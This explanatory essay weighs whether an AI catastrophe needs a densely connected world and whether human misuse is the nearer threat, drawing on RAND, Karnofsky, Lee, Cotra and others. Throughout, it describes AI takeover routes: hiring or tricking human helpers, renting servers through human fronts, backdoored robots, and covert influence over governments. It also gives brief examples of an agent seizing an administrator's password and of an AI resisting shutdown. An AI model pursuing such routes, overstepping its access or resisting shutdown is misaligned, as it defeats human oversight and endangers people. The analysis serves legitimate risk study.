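# Does a catastrophe from AI require a connected world, and is human misuse the nearer danger?

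## What the two claims say

Researchers and writers disagree about how far the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on communication networks, and two claims recur in their debate. The connectivity claim is that an AI could take over or destroy civilisation only in a highly connected world, where power stations, banks, factories and people can all be reached through a network. The misuse claim is that people who use AI as a tool on those same networks are the larger danger in the near term. Each claim needs its own evidence, although people sometimes present them together as though one supported the other.

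The dispute is part of a wider one about human extinction from AI. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, recounts that leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay replying to sceptics of this risk, sums up their objection that computers have no arms or legs and that someone can always turn them off. A network weakens both parts of the objection, because a program on a network can open a valve, or pay a person to open it, and may be running in more places than anyone can switch off. This matters most for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.

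Connectivity means how far someone or something can reach and influence machines, organisations and people through communication networks. Dependence means how badly an essential service suffers when a network or system it uses stops working. The two often increase together, but not always. A hospital may have thousands of devices online and still treat patients from paper records when those devices fail, while a remote pumping station may depend on a single radio link. Both are critical infrastructure, meaning services whose failure endangers life or public order.

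### Strong and weak forms

The strong form of the connectivity claim is that an AI catastrophe can happen only in a highly connected world, so its probability in a sparsely connected one is zero. The weak form is that connectivity makes a catastrophe easier, faster or wider. A sparsely connected world would then have a lower probability of catastrophe, but not zero.

One workable route to catastrophe without dense connectivity would refute the strong form of the claim, that catastrophe requires a connected world, but not the weak form, that connectivity raises the risk. Similarly, drownings in landlocked countries show that people can drown without a coast, but not whether coasts are dangerous.

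Much depends on what counts as "workable". Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to a study by the American research institute RAND, describes one possibility, in which an AI that already ruled over people could order one part of the population to kill another, with simple weapons and no need to hurry. The killing would not require networked machinery, but the scenario begins after the AI has gained control, and networks would probably matter most before that point. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies, gives the example of Francisco Pizarro, who captured the Inca emperor with a few hundred Spaniards and broke up the command structure that held millions of people together. Pizarro had no digital network to exploit, but he had ships, weapons, a civil war to take advantage of, and an enemy already weakened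 by disease, none of which an AI inside one building would start with.

Defenders can also keep the strong form true by defining "connected" broadly. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that an AI needs some channel to affect anything outside itself, and that a person who acts on its written advice can be that channel. If one reader at one screen counts as a connected world, the claim is true but trivial. The version worth testing is that a catastrophe requires dense connectivity, meaning that much of the world's machinery can receive commands from elsewhere.

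Timothy Lee comes close to that version in his newsletter, Understanding AI. His readers quote him as arguing that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would begin with none of them. In the discussion, someone who appears to be Lee concedes that humanity would be in trouble if it put a hostile AI in charge of everything, and concludes that people should keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure. On the other side of the debate, Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) lists extensive connectivity between global infrastructure and the AI among the assumptions behind a sudden, "decisive" catastrophe, as opposed to one that accumulates.

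The misuse claim also has a strong form, which is that over the next few years, people using AI will cause harm sooner, more often, and more severely than AI acting on its own. The weak form is that at least one of these three comparisons is true.

Either claim can be true without the other. Even if a catastrophe requires dense connectivity, much of the world already has it, so an AI acting on its own could still be the larger danger. If instead an AI could take over a world of telephones and paper files by persuasion alone, people with AI tools might still do more damage in the next few years, because some of them already want to.

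The claim that too little of the world's machinery is online for an AI to run it does not imply that people are the nearer threat, because a cable that carries an attack on a person's orders will carry the same attack when no person gave the order. If people are the nearer threat, there must be another reason, perhaps their motives, their money, or their ability to walk into a building.

### Four things an AI might need connections for

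The most familiar route to catastrophe is control of machines. *AI takeover*, by the campaign group PauseAI, describes a takeover that can include hacking into virtually every system on the internet. Hacking may be unnecessary, though. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* predicts that people will hand over control themselves. It argues that the most capable system will also be the most useful, and that firms that check its every decision will lose to firms that don't. The essay gives its author's own views, not necessarily those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond humans in all intellectual capacities). On both accounts, the machines must accept commands over some link, but the accounts differ over who opens it. That difference matters a good deal for defence, because stronger passwords can't stop owners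 from giving an AI access.

Reaching people takes far less connectivity. A text channel is enough, because the people contacted can do the physical work. TakeoverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* treats this as a route to takeover in its own right. Readers of Understanding AI gave more everyday examples: anyone can earn money at a remote job and use it to hire strangers in a city they never visit, and warehouse workers already pack and ship items on a computer's instructions. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* questions whether an AI could successfully manipulate large groups of people. That doubt is about persuasion, so it doesn't depend on how good industrial networks are.

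Connections might also be necessary for damage to spread. A cascade is a failure that spreads because other parts of a system depend on the part that failed. For example, communications depend on electricity, and deliveries of food and medicine depend on communications. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, warns that building AI into infrastructure can connect previously separate domains, so that a local fault in one spreads to another. Sienicki and Sienicki point out, however, that a failure in a connected system will not necessarily spread, because spare capacity and emergency procedures may stop it.

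They also separate cascades from common-mode failures, in which several services fail because they share a weakness. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier worries about "class breaks", single flaws that expose every system of a given design and so can cause common-mode failures. Two water plants with the same faulty controller can fail on the same day even if they are not connected. An attacker still has to reach each plant, but the damage does not have to spread from one to the other.

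Finally, an AI might use networks to copy itself and keep running. Copying needs a path to other computers, and those computers need suitable chips, electricity and people to maintain them. Self-sufficient AI could maintain, power and reproduce its own hardware without human labour. An AI can also keep running without copying itself or leaving its data centre, because people depend on it. *Takeover Not Required* argues that once lives and livelihoods depend on AI, the expected harm from unplugging the best system rises with each generation, and that humanity is currently too divided to agree to do it.

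A person using an AI tool needs some of these connections more than others. To attack a power company from abroad, the person needs a route to its machines, just as a rogue agent would. But people already have bodies, accomplices and bank accounts, and if the provider shuts down one copy of the AI, they can often sign up for another. So cutting networks would probably hinder a rogue AI more than it would hinder a human group with members near the target.

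The links discussed so far are digital, but trade and air travel also connect the world by moving goods, people and germs. A world can be highly connected digitally but not physically, and each kind of connection bears on different harms. An intruder on another continent could take down a country's power grid even if the country had grounded its aircraft. Cutting every data cable would not keep out a pandemic that arrived on a flight. In a biological attack with AI assistance, the digital connection may matter only while the attackers are learning and preparing, because the disease then spreads through human contact and travel.

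### Grades of outcome

Whether a catastrophe needs connectivity depends on how bad an outcome must be to count as one. The grades of severity below are Sienicki and Sienicki's distinctions, with ordinary disruption added.

| Grade | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Costly disruption | Essential services fail and people may die, but repair restores the services |
| Catastrophe | Harm reaches a large part of civilisation; recovery may still be possible |
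| Irreversible collapse | People survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation |
| Permanent disempowerment | People survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose meaningful influence over the future |
| Extinction | No human being remains alive |

Irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction are all existential catastrophes. AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, is a form of disempowerment. It can end in extinction but need not.

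Sienicki and Sienicki write the relation between catastrophe and existential catastrophe as an identity. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause, E an existential outcome, and Q the probability that humanity avoids every existential outcome once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

They put no numbers into the formula, but it helps show where connectivity matters. Links that let damage spread mainly affect P(C). Q depends on whether survivors keep the people, knowledge and organisation to recover. Networks could help here as well as harm, since a society without communications has trouble organising repairs. The last term covers a slow handover of decisions to AI without any disaster on the way, and dependence affects it far more than spreading failures do.

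The strong connectivity claim looks too strong for disruption, because an AI that runs a single isolated plant could wreck it. The claim seems most plausible for catastrophe, because something has to spread the harm from one place to many, and networks are an obvious candidate. For extinction, the argument needs some further mechanism, because human populations are scattered and differ in how much they rely on infrastructure, so even the loss of every network would leave survivors. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, argued in May 2025 in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would be much harder to bring about than people assume. His argument is compatible with grave harm short of extinction, and The Sociable (2025) reported RAND's finding that an AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical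 systems and let it make decisions.

### Misuse, unsanctioned action and accident

The RAND condition "if someone programmed it to" shows why the misuse claim needs its own definitions. *TASRA* sorts risks by whose actions lead to them, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. Misuse, unsanctioned action and accident differ in these three ways.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to do harm. The system may work exactly as its maker intended. For example, in November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed what it described as the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI, and TakeoverBench cites this disclosure. The important measure in such cases is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with the other means available.

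An unsanctioned action is one that neither an AI agent's developer nor its user authorised. For example, an agent asked to fix a program might find that it lacks access to a file, take an administrator's password and carry on. It need not be hostile to do this. Extra access helps with many tasks, so an agent may seek it even when its goal is harmless.

An accident is harm that nobody intended and that no agent caused by exceeding its authority. *TASRA* uses the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. No single firm was responsible, and people later reversed the damage.

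Some cases involve both human misuse and unsanctioned acts by the AI. Gizmodo reported on a paper in which a bad actor, perhaps a terrorist or an admirer of machines, deliberately gives an AI the goal of preserving itself, and the AI then breaks free of its limits. Releasing the AI is misuse, but if it goes on to do things that even the person who released it never approved, those acts are unsanctioned. Both camps could claim such a case, so counting it under only one heading would favour that side. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI by its autonomy and the harm it could do, regardless of who gave it its goal, so his definition covers the released AI too. An AI with a human accomplice also needs fewer connections of its own, because the accomplice can rent the computers, pay the bills and plug in the cable.

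### What "larger near-term danger" means

"Larger" can mean more frequent or more severe. One danger can be more frequent than another but far less severe, and arguments about misuse often switch between the two meanings. "Near-term" here means within the next few years, counted from late 2026.

The more frequent danger may not be the one with the larger expected loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that misuse causes a hundred incidents a year, each doing one unit of harm, while AI acting on its own has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a loss of a million units. Misuse is far more frequent, but its expected loss is a hundred units a year, compared with a thousand for autonomous AI. If the chance of the autonomous AI loss were one in a hundred thousand, its expected loss would be only ten units, and misuse would lead on both measures. The ranking by expected loss therefore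 depends on a small probability that no record of past incidents can pin down, so a long list of AI-assisted crimes supports the misuse claim on frequency but doesn't settle it on severity.

Some writers do mean severity. In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it will confer and the lower barriers to dangerous technologies. He thinks the debate over whether it will "go rogue" has led people to dismiss the risk too quickly. By his argument, human misuse could cause an existential catastrophe, but this applies to the next few years only if superintelligence arrives by then. The argument also does not depend on a densely networked world, because a person who has learned to make a dangerous pathogen no longer needs the network they learned it from.

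## Arguments about whether an AI needs connected machinery

The argument that an AI catastrophe requires a connected world starts from the undisputed point that software can act only through what it can reach. Defenders add that most physical equipment does not take commands from outside, and that owners can disconnect the equipment that does. They conclude that an AI in a sparsely connected world could make plans but do little to carry them out. This conclusion also assumes that people will not do the physical work for the AI, which defenders don't always state. Most of the dispute is about that assumption and about whether owners would actually disconnect their machines.

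### The shortage of hands

Timothy Lee's argument is mostly about labour. He writes, in a passage quoted by a reader of Understanding AI, that few if any robots are agile enough to fix overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. An AI that broke into a power company's computers would still need the company's repair crews.

Replies in the same discussion, evidently by Lee, describe the obstacles a hostile AI would face in building an army, even with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The workers would eventually realise they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. A factory on a remote island would first need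 a port and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops around the world could make plenty of small arms, but a global war also takes heavy equipment, which needs bigger sites. Lee concludes that someone would notice and stop any non-state group, superintelligent or not, long before it became a global threat.

Even if nobody interfered, such a programme would take time. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. More intelligence would shorten the design work, but it is less clear how much it would shorten the rest. In a later discussion at Understanding AI, a reply that also appears to be Lee's gives the example of a rocket. A million AIs, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could design one very quickly, but somebody would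 still have to build and test it. Simulations can replace some of the tests, but they rely on simplifying assumptions that can only be checked against physical tests. A reader objected that engineers do not build skyscrapers by trial and error, because they have good models and plenty of past data. This is true of skyscrapers and probably of most familiar weapons, but the objection is weaker for a new kind of weapon, since there are no past data on how it behaves.

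Lee makes a good case that an AI could not quickly or secretly build its own army. His argument supports the connectivity claim less well, because an AI would face the obstacles he lists (permits, workers and materials) in a densely networked world too. He mainly shows that networks would not be enough for a takeover. Whether an AI could take over without them depends partly on whether it needs its own army.

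### Whether owners would disconnect

Lee's readers also discussed how to keep machines out of an AI's reach. One suggested that repair robots should obey only an on-site operator, who might control up to ten of them to keep the rule affordable. Another replied that any such rule would have to be enforced worldwide, against people with strong economic reasons to break it, and that inspectors can't easily tell whether a robot has a wireless connection. This reader preferred to ban robots with human-level dexterity, because inspectors can detect that more easily.

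The MIRI essay *Takeover Not Required* argues that owners probably would not want to disconnect AI, because unplugging it would do increasing harm. In its example, a hospital that saves a hundred lives a week adopts AI and then saves two hundred. Going back would now mean losing a hundred patients a week whom the hospital could have saved. Another example comes from 1931, when Thomas Edison died and the US government briefly considered cutting off all electric power for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights.

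The essay concedes that a tribute motivates people less than a threat to their existence would. But it argues that people act together against a threat only if they all believe in it, and that a shutdown that would kill people and cost billions of dollars would give its opponents plenty of reasons not to believe. This argument is most convincing for a system like the whole internet. A water company, by contrast, can take its own pumps offline without the agreement of foreign governments, and it can do so before it comes to rely on remote control. The premise that owners can disconnect therefore seems true of single plants, at least early on, and increasingly doubtful for shared systems that millions of people depend on.

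RAND has also looked at what to do if disconnection comes late. According to *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), its analysts discuss three responses to a catastrophic loss of control. These include partial shutdowns and designing a "hunter-killer" AI to destroy the rogue one. The latter suggests that the analysts don't count on being able to switch a rogue AI off.

### People as the missing hands

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI could get people to do its physical work. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website of their book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an AI could pay, blackmail or trick people, or simply ask them for help. They compare this to crime bosses running their empires from prison. They think an AI might need very few people, perhaps a couple of assistants with access to a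 biology laboratory.

Their evidence is on a smaller scale. Some AI systems have planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and another drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a chatbot that tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back. These cases show that text from a machine can bring people to a place and win their loyalty, even when no system is trying to. But going to a parade takes little effort, and complaining to a company is legal, so they do not show that people would do something dangerous or criminal for an AI. The comparison with crime bosses is also doubtful, because they already had an organisation, a reputation and friends on the outside when they went to prison.

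Lee thinks believers in an AI takeover misunderstand persuasion. In the later discussion at Understanding AI, he argues that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker and feel connected to them, and that talking face to face works better than a phone call, which works better than text. An AI starts with no friends and cannot meet anyone in person. He adds that if a stranger began asking a company's employees oddly specific questions, the company would probably work out what was happening and tell staff to stop answering. A reader pointed out that large organisations still fall for fraudulent emails. Only experiments can show how persuasive AI systems are. But an AI could get much of the work done just by paying for it, since a courier or machine shop doing an ordinary job has little reason to ask who the customer really is.

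Secrecy is harder to keep with more helpers. Suppose that each of *n* helpers has a probability *p* of reporting the plan, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If, for illustration, *p* is 1 per cent, the plan has about a 90 per cent chance of staying secret with ten helpers, 37 per cent with a hundred, and almost zero with a thousand. Lee's robot factory has many workers who can see what they are making, so both *n* and *p* are high. In Yudkowsky and Soares's laboratory, *n* is two. If each helper sees only a harmless-looking part of the work, *p* may be close to zero, and even a large workforce then gives little protection. The formula is only a rough guide because real helpers talk to each other, but it explains why the two sides reach such different conclusions about secrecy.

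In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the Cold Takes essay that Lee was answering with his trillion-dollar example, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity through their numbers, even if they were no smarter than people. He asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that AI systems about as capable as people coordinate to overthrow humanity. Developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained the first one could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky puts that at 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. This is a rough estimate, based on a cost model by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the assumption that the system arrives around 2036. He then compares these AIs to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only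 the internet. He thinks that disembodied AIs should worry us for the same reason that such a planet should.

He accepts that the threat of being unplugged would hinder the AIs. But human allies could rent servers and property for them, so the authorities would see only something that belonged to a person. Or the AIs could trick a company into believing that its servers were doing the company's own work. They could use such a "headquarters" to earn money, recruit more people and develop weapons.

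Karnofsky's other planet has the internet, though. If his argument works, it shows that AIs could defeat humanity without bodies and without controlling any machinery at the start. It does not show that they could do so without a network, because the several hundred million remote workers in his argument need one to reach customers, banks and recruits.

### Kasirzadeh's two pathways

In all these arguments, an AI, or many AIs acting together, has a plan. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls that kind of catastrophe decisive and compares it with one that needs no plan.

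She finds that the decisive pathway assumes extensive connectivity, a superintelligence that sets off the disruption, and dependencies that mostly run one way, so the system does not correct itself. Her example is the paperclip maximiser, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computers because they help it make paperclips. More computers make it more capable, which helps it acquire still more, and each round leaves people less able to intervene.

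Kasirzadeh mentions connectivity when describing scenarios that other writers have proposed. She doesn't argue that every sudden catastrophe must spread this way, so her mention of it doesn't support the strong form of the claim. The two laboratory assistants would be a counterexample if their project could succeed, because an epidemic spreads through human contact however few machines are online.

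On the accumulative pathway, smaller disruptions build up and make society less able to recover, until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The disruptions come from many AI systems, each affecting only some parts of society. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, when AI is built into household devices, city services and businesses. Criminals hijack smart appliances and use them to attack power grids and communication networks. Convincing fakes have made it hard for people to agree on facts. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and trading algorithms have made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts cause the markets to collapse, distrust hinders a common response, failures of AI systems spread to healthcare and communications, and regional conflicts grow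 into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. She replies that none of them was as interconnected as ours, and points out how quickly COVID-19 grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread fast, but most economies and supply chains recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh says that the hypothesis still needs testing with simulations, and she gives no probability for any step in her story.

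The accumulative pathway needs a densely connected world at least as much as the decisive one, so it can't be a counterexample to the strong connectivity claim. It does change which connections matter, because the collapse spreads through the links among markets, power grids, news and governments, and no single AI has to reach all of them. Keeping AI away from industrial controls would therefore remove only part of the danger. Many of the disruptions in the story are also misuse by criminals and propagandists rather than AI acting on its own.

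### Removing the links one at a time

A worked example can show how much each kind of link matters. Suppose a company runs a great many copies of an AI in one data centre, and each copy is about as good as a skilled person at a computer. Suppose also that the AI aims at lasting control over people, though this is not a prediction. The times below are rough judgements, because nobody has tried this.

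In a fully connected world, an AI could also use robots and drones, either by hijacking them or because their owners had already put it in charge of them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so a capable AI might get more out of them than their makers have.

Without robots or drones, an AI could still send commands to networked power stations, pumps, banks and warehouses, so it could cause disruption just as quickly, perhaps within minutes of gaining access. A reader of Understanding AI suggested that it could also misuse an online mapping service to send large numbers of drivers wherever it chose. Lee, or someone who appears to be him, replied that he had trouble seeing how traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones would lead to taking over the world. To hold power, the AI would need people to repair and guard whatever it had seized, and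 it would have to use fear or rewards to get enough of them to do so before others disconnected it.

The next step is to take the plants off the network, so that only staff on site can operate them. The AI can no longer black out a city directly, although it might bribe somebody who works at the power station. It still has the public internet, where it can earn money, break into office computers, copy itself to rented servers and hire people. Karnofsky's headquarters and the hired laboratory therefore both remain possible. But the AI now has to wait for contracts, deliveries and experiments, which probably means months for a small laboratory project and years for anything that needs a factory. It has to go unnoticed throughout, and keep its money where no government can freeze it.

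If the AI also loses the public internet and runs only on a private network inside the company, it can't recruit strangers or rent servers, and it has no easy way to copy itself out of the building. But the company still wants its work, so employees will carry its designs, software and advice outside. Karnofsky mentions that people might unwittingly manufacture robots with back doors, which are hidden features that let someone else take control. Without an outside connection, the AI couldn't send such a robot new orders, so it would have to put its instructions in the design. This route would probably take years, because the company has to build and sell the products before they can have any effect. It also assumes that customers install things they don't fully understand, which MIRI's essay predicts they will do anyway.

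Finally, if an AI could only hold a text conversation with a few people, the harm it could do would depend almost entirely on who they were. An office worker could do little harm directly but could reconnect the AI to a network, which may be the most valuable thing it could ask for. Someone with laboratory training could do more, although experiments are needed to find out how much an AI's advice would help. A head of state could do more still. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that becomes the secret adviser of a government, with North Korea as a suitable case, and rules through human puppets. The AI would then act through the state's officials and telephones instead of a computer network. The essay acknowledges that taking over one country takes time, during which other AIs could take over other countries. An adviser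 would probably need years to gain that much influence, and it would need someone who trusted it, kept the secret and was obeyed by others.

If the AI can't talk to people either, it can do nothing outside the building. Each cut before that removes some routes and makes the rest slower, with more things that have to go right. Defenders gain time to notice the plan, and they can watch a few people more closely than the whole internet. Having fewer routes may also affect whether an AI tries at all. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, classic analyses of AI risk lean heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and by many different paths. Without that assumption, an AI has a harder choice, because if it tries and fails, it could lose whatever it would have gained by cooperating.

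### Who would maintain the data centres

Even with plenty of connections and willing helpers, an AI that wanted to kill everyone would need industry to supply its data centres with electricity and spare parts. If it destroyed that industry, it would destroy itself. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* that there is no digital realm independent of physical infrastructure. They use this to explain why an AI would want material resources, but it also means that losing those resources could destroy the AI.

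Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone based on this dependence. *Self-sufficient AI*, published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, and the physical infrastructure that supports them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. With hardware like today's, such a population would need robots to repair the power plants and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips on them and build new data centres. Later it would have to find new materials and sources of power, and perhaps protect itself against disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

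The definition covers what people have built as well as what AI can do. AI systems might be clever enough to run a power station with robots, but if people still did that work, the AIs might not be able to build the robots in time after the people died. Cotra expects this gap to last a couple of years at most, because she thinks AI companies and chipmakers will automate as fast as they can once AIs can handle every part of their own production. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

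Cotra and Lee debated this forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Asterisk, June 2026). Lee gave it a less than 10 per cent chance of happening within twenty years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of never happening. His median estimate was fifty years.

Lee's main reason is that machines spread through the physical world much more slowly than software does. Six years earlier he had written about Starship's delivery robots, which carried lunches along the pavements of an American university at four miles an hour. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere, but they still haven't, even though the company has grown a great deal. Humanoid robots are much harder to build, because the human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely. They also have to last, because a human body can work for decades and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth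 buying. Lee expects firms to keep using specialised machines for 95 to 99 per cent of a job and to hire a person for the rest. Those people would have to be spread around the world, since a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site.

He also argues that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

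Cotra replied that firms are already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that poor software probably limits them more than poor bodies do. If so, better AI would make the existing designs useful. She expects AI systems to learn the chip workers' unwritten knowledge through training, because automating that work would be profitable, or to work it out quickly by experiment. She also thinks very advanced AI could instead direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that clever enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks it might take decades.

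Lee and Cotra agree on much of what would count as evidence. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots would suggest he was wrong, even if their hands were poor. Cotra said that total stagnation in general-purpose robotics would make her forecast a later date for the robot path. Lee's examples are a good reason for caution about how fast robots will spread, but they have little bearing on her biological path, for which she has no working example either. The disagreement matters less over the next few years than it seems to, because even Cotra considers self-sufficiency by 2031 possible but not likely.

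The number of people an AI population still needs may be a more useful measure for the near term. Cotra guessed that it is tens of millions today, and Lee agreed. She thinks takeover by coercion becomes a much more serious possibility when the number falls to thousands or hundreds, because a few willing defectors or threatened workers would then be enough. Lee doubts it will fall that far while robots still need human help. But he accepts that at least a decade before full self-sufficiency, an AI could in theory run a whole society by giving orders to people wearing cameras and earpieces, though he hopes people would not put up with it.

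### Why maintenance limits extinction most

The maintenance argument gives more reason to doubt that AI would cause human extinction than to doubt that people would lose control, as the society of cameras and earpieces shows. An AI that needs human workers has a strong reason to keep them alive, but it doesn't need to leave them in charge. Cotra says in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while depending on people for key physical tasks. Such an AI would depend heavily on connectivity, since it would have to reach tens of millions of workers and know whether they obeyed.

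A gradual loss of control would require even less of the AI. Engineers would keep maintaining data centres because somebody paid them to, so no one would have to threaten them. An AI's need for working infrastructure would also do little to prevent disruption. It could black out one country while its own servers ran in another, or cause damage that repair crews fixed within weeks.

Even for extinction, the maintenance argument holds only if the AI wants to keep running and correctly judges what it needs. An AI might have a goal it could complete before the power failed, or it might overestimate its robots. It might also survive without replacing all of industry at once, if a few robots could run on solar panels and salvaged spare parts while they built more. Modern supply chains are so complicated that this could easily fail, but a reckless AI might still try it.

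People who use AI as a weapon are another exception. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't expect to survive has no reason to care whether anyone maintains the data centres afterwards. The need for maintenance therefore restrains an AI acting for itself more than one acting for such a group.

An AI that does plan to survive may be most at risk before it is self-sufficient. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* argues that an AI that has taken over a country is most vulnerable to outside strikes while it is building that infrastructure. The AI would have to build quickly and, at first, in secret, but mines, chip factories and robot plants are hard to hide, for the same reasons that Lee gives about secret armies.

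### Which form of the claim survives

The strong form of the connectivity claim is true only if an AI can't cause a catastrophe through a few people: the laboratory assistants, the ruler with a secret adviser, or the company that builds what its AI designs. Lee's argument about factories and permits doesn't rule out these routes, so the claim is unproven and probably too strong. But nobody has refuted it by showing that one of the routes would work, and all of them depend on persuasion or secrecy that an AI may not be able to achieve.

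The weak form has much better support. Dense connections give an AI more routes, let it act faster and reduce the number of people whose help it needs. In work on the physical economy, Lee argues that connections alone would not give an AI lasting control, because people would still have to do the repairs.

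## Scenario studies and crisis exercises

One way to test these arguments is to work through a catastrophe step by step and look for the step that fails. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND did this for human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Vermeer explained in Scientific American that they asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction if some people survived.

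The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would refute this. They looked for one in nuclear war, disease and climate change, which many people already consider existential dangers, and worked out what an AI would have to do in each case. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, so failing to refute it is weaker evidence of safety than it may sound.

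### Nuclear weapons, disease and deliberate warming

The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Strikes on the places with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

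The Sociable describes the three ways the team thought AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI could deceive the people who make those decisions with false messages about an adversary or falsified technical data. Or it could get into the control systems without permission. Only the last of these requires launch systems that an outsider can reach over a network. Deception requires access to officials or to the instruments they trust, and a person with an AI tool could attempt it too. In its reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory points out that the full report treats both deception and unauthorised control as serious risks. The report rules out extinction in these cases only because some people would survive a nuclear winter.

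Disease worried the team more. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To reduce humanity to 5,000, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million. The team still thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that came close to killing everyone, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world.

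The 800,000 survivors may have a worse chance than their number suggests, because they would be scattered. If survival were a matter of luck, a city of a million people would have about a hundred survivors, who would need to find food and each other without working power or telephones. Communities that had escaped infection would be much better off because they would still have their families, skills and local organisation. Vermeer considers these communities the main obstacle to extinction. Some people would inevitably isolate themselves from a disease that threatened the whole species, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way.

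Physical connections matter more than digital ones in this scenario, because isolated communities survive by having little travel or outside contact. Digital connections might even protect them, since a village that hears about an epidemic early can close its roads. An AI would need robots, drones or human accomplices to reach such places, at a time when most drivers, pilots and repair crews were dead. RAND's report, as The Sociable quotes it, adds that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The team could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but did not rule it out.

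A combination of methods might succeed where each would fail alone. The report gives the example of a less lethal pathogen followed by nuclear strikes on the remaining population centres. It also warns that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Estimates of how many people would survive a single threat are therefore only a rough guide to the combined effect of several.

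Deliberate warming came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team thought people could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

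RAND's report calls this a true extinction threat but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. A government with a large chemical industry might be able to do the same without AI. An AI could order the materials over a network, but it would still need factories and workers, and it would have to hide an enormous industrial project. The scenario is therefore better evidence that people could cause human extinction than that AI could.

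### Four requirements for extinction

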